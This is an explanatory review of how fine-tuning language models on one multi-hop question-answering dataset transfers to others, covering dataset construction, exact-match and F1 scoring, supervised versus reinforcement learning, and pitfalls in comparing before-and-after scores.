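# Fine-tuning on one multi-hop reasoning dataset: transfer to other datasets and the effect of in-context examples on the test

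## What does it mean to train on one multi-hop dataset and test on another?

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question by combining two or more facts from different places. Since 2018 researchers have published several large datasets of such questions, which they use both to train language models and to measure how well the models reason. In one common experiment, they fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, here taken from one dataset (the source dataset). They then test the model on another dataset that was not used in fine-tuning (the target dataset). A higher score on the target dataset suggests that the model learned something about combining facts, whereas a model that improves only on the source dataset has probably learned only patterns specific to that dataset.

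Every dataset already sets some questions aside for testing, but *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions* (Hartill, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to test on a second dataset too. People who write questions have habits, and if the same person wrote both the training and test questions, a model can do better on the test by recognising that person's style. Questions from another dataset usually have different writers, so this is less likely to help.

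Most of these experiments use open models with roughly 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by 2026 standards.

### One question and several ways to answer it

"Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" is a two-hop question from the MuSiQue dataset. The first hop is to identify the first President, Sam Nujoma, and the second is to identify his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. The question doesn't name Nujoma, but a reader needs his name to make the second hop. Researchers call this linking name a bridge entity. Han and Gardent (2025) split another MuSiQue question the same way in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*. To find out when Allied troops landed in the region where the Semitic Phoenicians settled, a reader must first identify the region and then find the date of the landing there.

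*Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines the number of hops as the number of separate contexts that the reasoning needs, regardless of how many inference steps it takes. By this definition, deciding which of two people was born first takes two hops, one for each birth date, even though comparing the dates is a third step.

The answer to the Namibia question can take several forms. For MuSiQue's scoring program, it should be the two-word name alone. In a yes/no dataset, the question would become "Did Hifikepunye Pohamba succeed the first President of Namibia?" and the answer would be a single "yes". In many recent experiments, the model writes a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to end its response with the answer between an opening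 and a closing "answer" tag. *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows three responses to one question about a band's record label, all ending in the word "jazz": a plain chain of thought, a chain with a numbered citation after each step, and a chain with a short quotation as well.

A program that compares strings may reject some of these, even though a human marker would accept any of them. The answer format (the length, labels, tags and style of the output, and the position of the final answer) therefore matters a lot in this field.

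### The five datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence. The table gives their outward features. The test sizes are the ones that papers commonly use.

| Dataset | Hops | Answer | Test questions | Supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | short span, some yes/no | 7,405, or a sample of 500 | supplied (10 paragraphs) or retrieved |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2 or 4 | short span, some yes/no | 12,576, or a sample of 500 | supplied (10 paragraphs) or retrieved |
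| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | short span | 2,417, or a sample of 500 | supplied (20 paragraphs) or retrieved |
| StrategyQA | 2 or more steps, unstated | yes/no | 490 outside the training portion; practice varies | retrieved or absent |
| Bamboogle | 2 | short answer | 125 | retrieved or absent |

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest of these datasets. Crowd workers saw two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and wrote a question that needed both. In about three quarters of cases, a hyperlink joined the two articles, and the linked article supplied the bridge entity. The remaining pairs came from 42 hand-made lists of similar things, so that a worker could ask, for example, whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant had played for more basketball teams. The dataset has 112,779 questions. Most answers are spans, which are strings such as names, dates or numbers that a system can copy from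 the text. In a sample of 100 questions, 6 had a yes/no answer. Each question comes with the two paragraphs that the worker saw, mixed with eight distractors, which are similar paragraphs that do not help answer it. In a harder version, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a program to generate the questions. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), combines Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. For example, one triple gives Nancy Hanks Lincoln as Abraham Lincoln's mother, and another gives James Hanks as her father. One of 28 logical rules joins the two, and a template turns the result into a question about Lincoln's maternal grandfather. *ConRAG* (2026) points out that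 a question of this type contains no hint of the bridge (here, Nancy Hanks Lincoln), because the word "grandfather" covers both relations. Only 7,478 of the 192,606 questions are of this "inference" type. The largest group, the 86,979 "compositional" questions, names both relations, as in a question about the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*. The rest compare two things, either directly or through a bridge, such as by asking which of two films had the older director.

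Papers disagree on how many hops 2Wiki has. *STEPER* (2025) describes it as a two-hop dataset, while *MuSiQue* counts both two-hop and four-hop questions in it. The difference comes from the bridge-comparison questions, which each require four paragraphs, such as one for each of two films and one for each film's director.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) were dissatisfied with both datasets, and in *MuSiQue* they wanted questions that a model could answer only by making every hop. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. Then they removed that name from the second question and gave the question to a trained model. If the model could still find the answer, the second question did not depend on the first, and they dropped the pair. This left 26.5% of the candidate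 second questions. They combined the remaining pairs into chains and branching graphs of two to four hops, and 17 selected crowd workers rewrote these as single natural questions. The development set has 2,417 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. Of these questions, 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

Questions in all three datasets spell out the reasoning to some degree, but those in StrategyQA leave it out. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) contrast the title question of their paper, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" Both questions require the same steps, but only the second mentions them. To get questions like the first, they gave each worker a single Wikipedia title such as "silk", a short description and the required answer (yes or no), but no paragraph to paraphrase. The collection process rejected questions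 that a set of language models answered easily. Other workers then broke the questions into steps and matched the steps to evidence in Wikipedia. The dataset has 2,780 questions. According to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023), 2,290 of them are training examples, and a question takes 2.93 reasoning steps and 2.33 paragraphs of evidence on average.

Bamboogle is much smaller, with only 125 two-hop questions, so scores on it are noisy. Ofir Press and colleagues, who study why models that know two facts often fail to combine them, wrote the questions by hand. They kept questions that a popular search engine answered wrongly even though Wikipedia contains both facts. The questions come without paragraphs, so a model answers from memory or with a search tool.

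*Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) notes that the official test sets of HotpotQA and MuSiQue are not public, so researchers usually test on the development sets. The test sizes in the table differ because some papers use a whole development set and others use part of it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scores all 2,417 MuSiQue questions, while many papers, including Li and colleagues, Kabra and colleagues and *STEPER*, use 500 questions to save computing time. Those 500 may not be the same from paper to paper. *KGCaRe* (2026) draws a stratified sample of 475 span questions and 25 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, while Kabra and colleagues sample at random. Two papers that both report a HotpotQA score may therefore have used different questions, and often different paragraphs too.

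### How the scoring works

Exact match and F1 are the usual scores for short answers. Both begin with normalisation, in which the program typically lowercases the text and strips punctuation and articles. Exact match then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's:

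F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model answers the Namibia question with "President Hifikepunye Pohamba". Exact match is 0 because of the extra word. Precision is 2/3 because two of the three words are right, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. (Trivedi and colleagues give the same figure for "President Barack Obama" against "Barack Obama".) If the model instead writes a full sentence, "Sam Nujoma's successor was Hifikepunye Pohamba", and the program takes all of it as the answer, precision falls to 2/6 and F1 to 0.5. That is lower than the F1 of 0.67 that a model would get for only half the name, "Hifikepunye", even though the full sentence is correct.

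Researchers have some ways to keep an answer's wording or format from affecting its score. MuSiQue has official answer aliases, which are alternative forms of the same answer, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* accepts any of them as an exact match. Answer tags let the scoring program ignore everything outside them, but only if the model uses the tags. For StrategyQA, the score is the percentage of correct yes/no answers.

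### Two ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce text from another source, either a bare answer or a full solution. Training adjusts the parameters to make each word of that text more probable given the words before it. In a typical case, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write reasoning with quotations and citations for 5,000 MuSiQue training questions. They discarded every solution with a wrong answer, a made-up citation or any of several other faults, which left 1,358. They then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these solutions, some simpler exercises and general instruction data. Each word in the stock phrase "The answer is" counts as much in training as each word of the name that follows it. Because the procedure doesn't separate reasoning from writing style, the model learns both together.

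Reinforcement learning (RL), as this field uses it, needs no written solutions. The model writes its own, and a checker scores only the final answer. Kabra and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model attempt each question several times, 16 in the case of their smaller models. Each attempt gets a reward, such as its F1 score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. When all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Format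 also affects the reward, because the checker reads the answer from between the tags. A model that reasons correctly but omits the tags gets no reward for that attempt.

### Measuring the transfer

The number of interest is how much the fine-tuning changed the score on the target dataset. The transfer gain is

transfer gain = (fine-tuned model's score on the target dataset) − (starting model's score on the target dataset), both under the same prompt.

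A strict measure of transfer compares a model before and after fine-tuning with the same kind of prompt. A prompt often contains exemplars, which are solved examples placed before the test question. Testing without any is called zero-shot, and testing with one is called one-shot. Exemplars and fine-tuning both show the model what kind of output to produce, so a change in the number of exemplars can look like an effect of training. Li and colleagues test their fine-tuned model on HotpotQA with no exemplars and get an exact match of 50.9% with chain of thought. Plain Vicuna, with five exemplars, gets 30.5%. The 20.4-point gap is large, and it is somewhat impressive that the fine-tuned model needed no exemplars, but the gap is not strictly a transfer gain because the training and the prompt both changed. Vicuna's zero-shot score would show how much each contributed.

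Transfer gain is also a difference in points. Papers sometimes report it as a percentage of the starting score, which makes gains from a low start look large. Kabra and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, improved its F1 by 56% to 131% on real-world datasets after training on invented ones. Its F1 on MuSiQue started at 0.14, so doubling it would add 14 points and still leave the model wrong most of the time.

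### What changes between source and target

Researchers call a test on unfamiliar data an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. There is no common rule for how the data must differ, so the term is only useful if they also state the difference. Han and Gardent describe a distribution shift as a change in the domain, the types of question and so on. Hartill and colleagues call a question unseen if its dataset was not among the training datasets, and they note that other studies define the term differently. In their own experiment, they label MuSiQue "partially seen" because the retrieval component had trained on its questions. At least six things can change between training on the source dataset and testing on the target.

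The facts usually change between datasets, but not completely. HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue all draw on Wikipedia, which most language models were trained on, and the datasets can overlap. Trivedi and colleagues kept the single-hop questions, answers and paragraphs in MuSiQue's training set out of its test questions, but this doesn't prevent overlap between those test questions and HotpotQA's training set.

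The wording of questions may barely change between datasets. Ho and colleagues derived 2Wiki's templates for comparison questions from 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data, replacing the names with slots. The sentence patterns in 2Wiki's comparison questions will therefore be familiar to a model trained on HotpotQA. StrategyQA's short, oblique questions are worded much less like HotpotQA's.

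Some pairs of datasets differ in how many hops their questions require. A model trained on HotpotQA has seen two-hop questions, but 1,165 of the 2,417 questions (48%) in MuSiQue's development set require more than two hops. A single average score on MuSiQue therefore combines performance on new two-hop questions with performance on questions that require more hops, while scores reported by hop count show the two separately.

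The retrieval setting can have a very large effect on scores, even when the questions stay the same. In the HotpotQA paper, Yang and colleagues trained a model on supplied paragraphs, and it reached an F1 of 58.3 on the development set. When the model had to answer the same questions from ten paragraphs found by a search, F1 dropped to 34.4. Nearly all of the loss fell on bridge questions, which leave one of the things to look up unnamed. Their F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4, while comparison questions, which name both things, lost only about four points. The model's ability to reason was the same in both tests, but a reader who saw only the two overall scores could easily mistake the drop for a failure to generalise.

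Answer format changes sharply between HotpotQA, where about one answer in twenty is yes or no, and StrategyQA, where all of them are. Datasets can also differ in format in less obvious ways. Han and Gardent fine-tuned a model to split questions into sub-questions. The version trained on MuSiQue exactly matched 16% of MuSiQue's reference splits, while a version trained on Break, another dataset of split questions, matched none. Break's annotators had to write in a restricted vocabulary, with steps such as "return the city that #1 is based in", and MuSiQue uses ordinary questions, so even a perfect split in Break's style would score zero. Format probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since a more lenient measure of word overlap also fell, though much less, from 0.74 to 0.54.

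Finally, the prompt is separate from both datasets. The experimenter chooses its instructions, exemplars and tags, and may choose different ones for each target dataset.

2Wiki and StrategyQA both count as out-of-distribution (OOD) tests for a model trained on HotpotQA. On 2Wiki, the model usually still reads ten Wikipedia paragraphs and copies out a short answer, and some questions follow patterns from the training data. On StrategyQA, it may be given no text, must work out the reasoning steps itself, and answers yes or no. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

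## Do gains from one multi-hop dataset carry over to others?

Gains from one multi-hop dataset usually carry over to others, but by very different amounts. Reported gains on multi-hop target datasets range from half a point to more than forty points. Much of that spread comes from how researchers measured the starting score, so a large reported gain does not always mean a large transfer.

### Training on MuSiQue alone

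In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters by RL on the 19,938 questions in MuSiQue's training set. They replaced the supplied paragraphs with a search tool. The model writes some reasoning, puts a query between two search tags and pauses. A program then pastes in the five best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model continues, searching again if necessary. The reward is the F1 of the final answer, except that an answer with an F1 of zero still earns 0.1 if the tags are right.

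The models trained on MuSiQue were tested with the same search tool on the full development sets of HotpotQA and 2Wiki, and on Bamboogle's 125 questions. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) reached an exact match of 43.5% on HotpotQA, 47.6% on 2Wiki and 42.4% on Bamboogle. The best of four prompting methods used with the untrained model reached 34.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. The trained model therefore led by about 9, 20 and 18 points on datasets it had not been trained on. Its lead on 2Wiki and Bamboogle was larger than its 14-point lead on MuSiQue.

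Because exact match favours short answers, Chen, Li and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With this judge, the leads were 11, 22 and 18 points, so differences in wording don't explain them.

These leads still don't measure transfer gains, because the comparison methods use different prompts. One, for example, alternates between searching and answering in a fixed pattern, while the trained model decides when to search. These numbers don't show how well the untrained model would have done with the trained model's prompt. The reward also rose steeply in the first 20 training steps and slowly after that. Some of the early rise probably came from learning to use the tags and the search tool, which would help on any dataset tested with the same tool.

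Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MuSiQue by RL, and they tested the untrained model with a multi-step search prompt similar to the one they used in training. Exact match, averaged over eight attempts at each question, rose from 7.9% to 44.1% on HotpotQA, from 8.3% to 47.5% on 2Wiki, and from 1.5% to 31.7% on MuSiQue.

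The starting scores look too low. Goel and colleagues found that the untrained model got 5.2% on HotpotQA when answering from memory, whereas the same model got 19.2% from memory in the tests by Chen, Li and colleagues. Neither test used a search tool, so the possible explanations are the prompt, the sampling, the choice of questions and the way the program picked out the answer. Both teams trained the model on the same dataset, and although their starting scores are 26 points apart, their trained models scored almost the same: 44.1% and 43.5% on HotpotQA, and 47.5% and 47.6% on 2Wiki. The match is partly luck, because the teams used different search tools and their MuSiQue scores differ by nine points.

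Goel and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the eight attempts was right. Training raised this from 35.4% of HotpotQA questions to 57.6%, a gain of 22 points, compared with 36 points for an average attempt. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model learning to give consistently the correct answers it had previously given only occasionally.

In the full version of their method, they added new training questions. For each of the 10,000 MuSiQue questions that their trained model answered worst or least consistently, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote a different question from the same documents. They kept a new question only if Gemini's answer from the correct documents agreed with its answer from 40 search results, which showed that the search tool could find the evidence. The additions raised the HotpotQA score from 44.1% to 48.3% and the 2Wiki score from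 47.5% to 51.9%.

The extra questions helped mainly with longer chains. On MuSiQue, the share of questions solved in at least one of eight attempts changed as follows:

| Hops in MuSiQue question | Untrained | Trained on MuSiQue | With added questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 36.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 33.7% | 35.1% |

The version without additions better isolates the effect of a single source dataset, because the other version also depends on Gemini's ability to write questions.

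### Ten pairs of datasets, two of which got worse

Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, tested ten source-to-target pairs as part of DC-CoT, a benchmark for distillation. Distillation here means SFT of a small "student" model on chains of thought written by a stronger "teacher". They report using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, as the student in all ten pairs, and compare its zero-shot score on the target dataset with its score after fine-tuning on the source.

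Only one pair has a multi-hop training dataset. After fine-tuning on StrategyQA, the model's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 54.8% to 64.2%. Both datasets consist of yes/no questions, which makes this transfer easy in one respect. The gain is also less impressive because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would be nearly as accurate.

The other pairs show how much the direction of transfer can matter. Fine-tuning on MATH, which consists of competition problems, raised accuracy on the easier grade-school problems of GSM8K from 19.6% to 80.7%, but fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered accuracy on MATH from 9.3% to 8.8%. The difference in difficulty may not explain the large gain on GSM8K. The best result that Zhang and colleagues got on GSM8K by training on GSM8K itself was lower, at 76.4%. The model could probably solve many of these problems before fine-tuning, and the zero-shot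 test failed to bring this out. Asking for a chain of thought didn't bring it out either, as it raised the zero-shot score only to 21.0%. On MATH, the same request raised the starting score to 11.8%, which makes the loss from fine-tuning on GSM8K three points instead of half a point.

The other loss was between two datasets of questions about images. Fine-tuning on Visual-CoT lowered accuracy on OK-VQA from 42.1% to 38.9%, while fine-tuning on OK-VQA left accuracy on Visual-CoT almost unchanged (44.5% to 44.6%). The size of the loss is uncertain because the main results in the same paper list zero-shot scores of 65.6% for OK-VQA and 42.1% for Visual-CoT. If someone swapped the two figures, the true loss is about 27 points.

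The remaining five pairs all improved, by between 6 and 22 points. They include two sets of science questions, two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and easier and harder tasks on the same simulated websites. In most of these pairs the source and target are similar, so they provide little evidence about transfer between dissimilar datasets.

### Training on invented facts

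The experiments by Kabra and colleagues are the most informative because their training data share no facts with the target datasets. The data came from four sources, all generated by simple programs.

Of the four sources, PhantomWiki is the closest to ordinary multi-hop questions. A program generates a fictional world of 25 people and an encyclopedia-style article about each person's family, friends, job and hobbies. It then generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The questions take one to nine hops, and the prompt includes all 25 articles. GSM-Infinite generates arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 20 operations. In the third source, the model reads a description of a family tree and names the relationship between two people. In the fourth, it works out which inhabitants of an island are lying.

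Four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained by reinforcement learning, and each run used 10,000 questions from a single source. Each model was then tested on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, with the supporting paragraphs and distractors supplied. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue, CofCA and SynthWorlds-RM. CofCA contains questions from the first three, rewritten so that remembered facts no longer give the answer. SynthWorlds-RM contains questions of two to six hops built from Wikidata.

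Scores rose on all five benchmarks, and the smallest models gained the most. Training on PhantomWiki gave Qwen3-0.6B relative gains of 56% to 131%. Its F1 on HotpotQA started at 0.36, so even a 56% gain would raise it to about 0.56. Qwen3-1.7B, which is almost three times as large, scored 0.59 without fine-tuning.

Training on the arithmetic word problems in GSM-Infinite also raised scores on HotpotQA, from 0.357 to 0.479 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.594 to 0.666 for Qwen3-1.7B. The models may have learned a general habit of working through steps and keeping track of intermediate results, since it's hard to see what else a problem about the number of wolves at a creek could teach them about answering questions on Wikipedia. A control run suggests that learning to put answers in the right tags accounts for much of the gain in one of the four models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but not in the other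 three.

Two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had less consistent results. Both started from higher scores, so they had less to gain. Kabra and colleagues also ran short of memory and had to cut attempts per question from 16 to 8 for one model and 4 for the other, which gives GRPO a noisier signal. Either cause could explain the weaker results.

To see whether the models had learned to handle longer chains, they tested them on new invented worlds and sorted the questions by difficulty. As training went on, scores rose at every level, including levels harder than any in the training data. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a fixed routine for questions of a certain length, and they couldn't have remembered the facts. It applies only to the invented worlds, though. The results by number of hops do not cover the real benchmarks, so they leave open whether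 the gain on MuSiQue came mostly from its two-hop questions. (The models' reasoning on MuSiQue did contain correct intermediate answers more often after training.)

The amount of training data also mattered. Kabra and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B every 500 training steps, and its scores on the real benchmarks kept rising throughout the single pass over the 10,000 questions. The scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct levelled off early, as one would expect if it was mainly learning the tags.

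Finally, they repeated the training with 10,000 real questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki or MuSiQue. On each of the three test sets, the model did best when trained on that dataset's own training set. The real questions also worked better than PhantomWiki. The model, training method and number of questions were the same, so the difference must come from the data. Training on HotpotQA therefore teaches something that helps on HotpotQA in particular, and training on other sources gives only part of the benefit.

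### A large gain that hardly transferred

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, got a very different result with a much larger model. They wanted training data for questions about legal contracts, where an answer may depend on several clauses. Their program extracts single facts from the contracts and links related ones into chains of up to eight. A teacher model (Gemini or DeepSeek) then writes a question that requires the whole chain and an answer that cites each fact's ID. They trained Qwen3-32B on 80,000 of these examples using SFT.

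They tested the model on about 20,000 questions from each teacher, based on contracts that were not in the training data. F1 rose from 21.7% to 38.6% on Gemini's questions and from 19.0% to 37.2% on DeepSeek's. They then tested it on 3,500 bridge questions from HotpotQA and 1,500 questions from MuSiQue. F1 on HotpotQA rose from 23.0% to 23.5% with Gemini's training data and to 23.6% with DeepSeek's. On MuSiQue it rose from 13.1% to 13.7% and 13.6%, respectively. The gains on HotpotQA are statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.021), but those on MuSiQue are not.

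All these tests were closed-book, so the model had to answer without any documents. This is hard but reasonable for HotpotQA, since a large model retains much of Wikipedia. It is rather strange for the contracts, because a model can only guess what a contract says unless it saw the text in its original training. The 17-point gain on contracts therefore probably means that the model learned what answers about contracts usually sound like.

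Other results in the paper support this conclusion. After training on Gemini's examples, the model cited at least one fact in 89% of its answers, up from 54%, but it found only 2.3% of the correct facts, slightly fewer than before. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues added relevant clauses to the prompt, F1 fell from 38.6% to 28.4% and the citations almost disappeared. A model that had learned to combine clauses should have done better when given them. The gain from training was also nearly the same for short and long chains, at 15.7 points for chains of up to three hops and 17.7 points for six or more.

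They conclude that the model mostly adapted to the style of legal answers. It may have learned very little multi-hop reasoning, so the half-point gain on HotpotQA is weak evidence that such reasoning doesn't transfer.

### Training on two datasets at once

Some researchers combine source datasets, which is sensible if the aim is a good model but makes it harder to tell which dataset a gain came from. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two models with a search tool on a mixture of HotpotQA and 2Wiki. The first stage used 350 questions and rewarded the model for searching and for using the right format, whether or not its answer was correct. The second stage used 8,148 questions and rewarded the F1 of the answer. The unseen test sets were MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

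They counted an answer as correct if the correct string appeared anywhere in it, which is more lenient than exact match. The table compares their trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two other ways of using the same model, a plain search followed by an answer and ReARTeR, which explores many possible solutions to each question at test time.

| Dataset | Used in training? | Plain search | ReARTeR | Trained model |
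|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | yes | 33.4% | 42.4% | 64.8% |
| 2Wiki | yes | 33.6% | 47.0% | 59.4% |
| Bamboogle | no | 16.8% | 43.8% | 50.4% |
| MuSiQue | no | 10.4% | 24.4% | 25.4% |

The trained model did much better than plain search on every dataset, including the two unseen ones, Bamboogle and MuSiQue. It beat ReARTeR by 22 and 12 points on the datasets used in training, by 7 on Bamboogle and by only 1 on MuSiQue. ReARTeR therefore achieved much of the same gain on the unseen datasets without this training, but it used more computation for each question. The trained model is still the more practical choice, though on MuSiQue its advantage is mostly speed.

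Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, while Chen, Li and colleagues trained the same model on MuSiQue. Both teams used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, so their results can be roughly compared. The model trained on HotpotQA and 2Wiki scored 75.0% and 65.0% on those two datasets, about 15 points more than the model trained on MuSiQue (60.3% and 50.1%). Both scored 54.4% on Bamboogle, which neither team used in training. These results may mean that models do better on the datasets they were trained on, but the model trained on MuSiQue had almost no advantage on MuSiQue (32.2% against 31.4%). The teams also used different prompts, search tools and copies of Wikipedia, so the comparison is only suggestive.

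### Why are some gains large and others close to zero?

The table below lists the main results on unseen datasets and the two pairs that got worse. Numbers in brackets are the number of test questions. The fourth column gives the type of prompt used for the starting score.

| Study | Source → target | Model and training | Starting prompt | Before → after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
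| Chen, Li and colleagues | MuSiQue → HotpotQA (7,405) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL | best of four others | 34.4 → 43.5 exact match | +9.2 |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | MuSiQue → 2Wiki (12,576) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL | best of four others | 27.9 → 47.6 exact match | +19.7 |
| Goel and colleagues | MuSiQue → HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL | similar | 7.9 → 44.1 exact match | +36.2 |
| Goel and colleagues | MuSiQue → 2Wiki | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL | similar | 8.3 → 47.5 exact match | +39.2 |
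| Zhang and colleagues | StrategyQA → BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | zero-shot | 54.8 → 64.2 accuracy | +9.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K → MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | zero-shot | 9.3 → 8.8 accuracy | −0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Visual-CoT → OK-VQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | zero-shot | 42.1 (or 65.6) → 38.9 accuracy | −3.2 (or −26.7) |
| Kabra and colleagues | PhantomWiki → HotpotQA (500) | Qwen3-0.6B, RL | documents supplied | 36 → at least 56 F1 | at least +20 |
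| Kabra and colleagues | GSM-Infinite → HotpotQA (500) | Qwen3-0.6B, RL | documents supplied | 35.7 → 47.9 F1 | +12.2 |
| Kabra and colleagues | GSM-Infinite → HotpotQA (500) | Qwen3-1.7B, RL | documents supplied | 59.4 → 66.6 F1 | +7.3 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | contracts → HotpotQA (3,500) | Qwen3-32B, SFT | closed-book | 23.0 → 23.5 F1 | +0.6 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | contracts → MuSiQue (1,500) | Qwen3-32B, SFT | closed-book | 13.1 → 13.7 F1 | +0.5 |
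| Song and colleagues | HotpotQA and 2Wiki → MuSiQue | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RL | plain search | 10.4 → 25.4 answer contained | +15.0 |

The sharpest contrast is between training on PhantomWiki, which raised HotpotQA scores by at least 20 points, and training on the contracts, which raised them by about half a point. The two experiments also differ in model size, training method, subject matter and whether the model could read any documents, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons within single studies help isolate some of these factors.

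A low starting score leaves more room for improvement. Qwen3-0.6B gained 12 points from GSM-Infinite and Qwen3-1.7B gained 7, but they closed about the same share of the gap between their starting scores and a perfect score (19% and 18%). The larger model may therefore have gained less only because it started higher. This is a guess, since there are only two models and they differ in both size and starting score. A low starting score also isn't enough to produce a large gain, since the contracts model started lower on HotpotQA than either of these models and its score barely changed.

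Fine-tuning clearly helps more when the training data is similar to the test data. Training Qwen3-0.6B on PhantomWiki raised its HotpotQA score by at least 20 points, while training it on the same number of arithmetic questions raised the score by 12. Training on HotpotQA's own training set raised it even more. HotpotQA's training questions resemble its test questions in wording, subject matter and answer style, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

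The training method also affects results when the data stay the same. Goel and colleagues trained the same model on MuSiQue with Search-R1, an earlier RL method, and with their own method, which also rewards the model for finding the right documents. Their method scored 6 points higher on MuSiQue and 14 points higher on both HotpotQA and 2Wiki. Some of this gap may be due to instability, since training with Search-R1 was prone to sudden collapses. Kabra and colleagues trained two models on GSM-Infinite with RL and with SFT, and RL led to a higher HotpotQA score for both.

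None of these studies isolates the effect of providing documents. In a closed-book test, a model that has become better at combining facts still fails if it doesn't remember them, so better reasoning could leave the score almost unchanged. To check this, one could give the contracts model the ten paragraphs that come with each HotpotQA question and test the PhantomWiki model without any. If the contracts model then gained ten points, its training did transfer but the closed-book test failed to show it, whereas if it still gained only half a point, the cause would lie in its training.

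## Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised fine-tuning?

RL produced most of the large gains on unseen multi-hop datasets, and SFT produced some of the smallest, but the studies differed in much more than the training method. Training the same model both ways gives a better comparison. The best-known experiment of this kind strongly favours RL, but several later ones suggest that much of RL's advantage came from the data and prompts used for SFT.

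### Changing the rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through the streets of a real city. In training it turns by naming a compass direction such as "northeast", but in the test it must use relative directions such as "slightly right". The prompt always states the current rule, so a model that follows its instructions should be able to adapt.

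Each task has a text version and an image version. Both training methods started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which had already received some SFT, and both used the same amount of computation. The table gives the share of GeneralPoints problems solved under the new rules, and the share of V-IRL steps at which the model chose the right action under the new rules.

| Task under new rules | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
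|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered all four. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be due to worse navigation alone, since even choosing at random among the few permitted turns would score higher than 1.3%. The model was probably still answering with compass directions.

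RL's gains on the card game are much smaller, at 3 to 3.5 points. They also depended on feedback during RL, when a program checked each answer and the model could revise a wrong one. In separate runs on the text version, RL gained 6 points under the new rules when the model had ten attempts at each problem, but only half a point when it had one.

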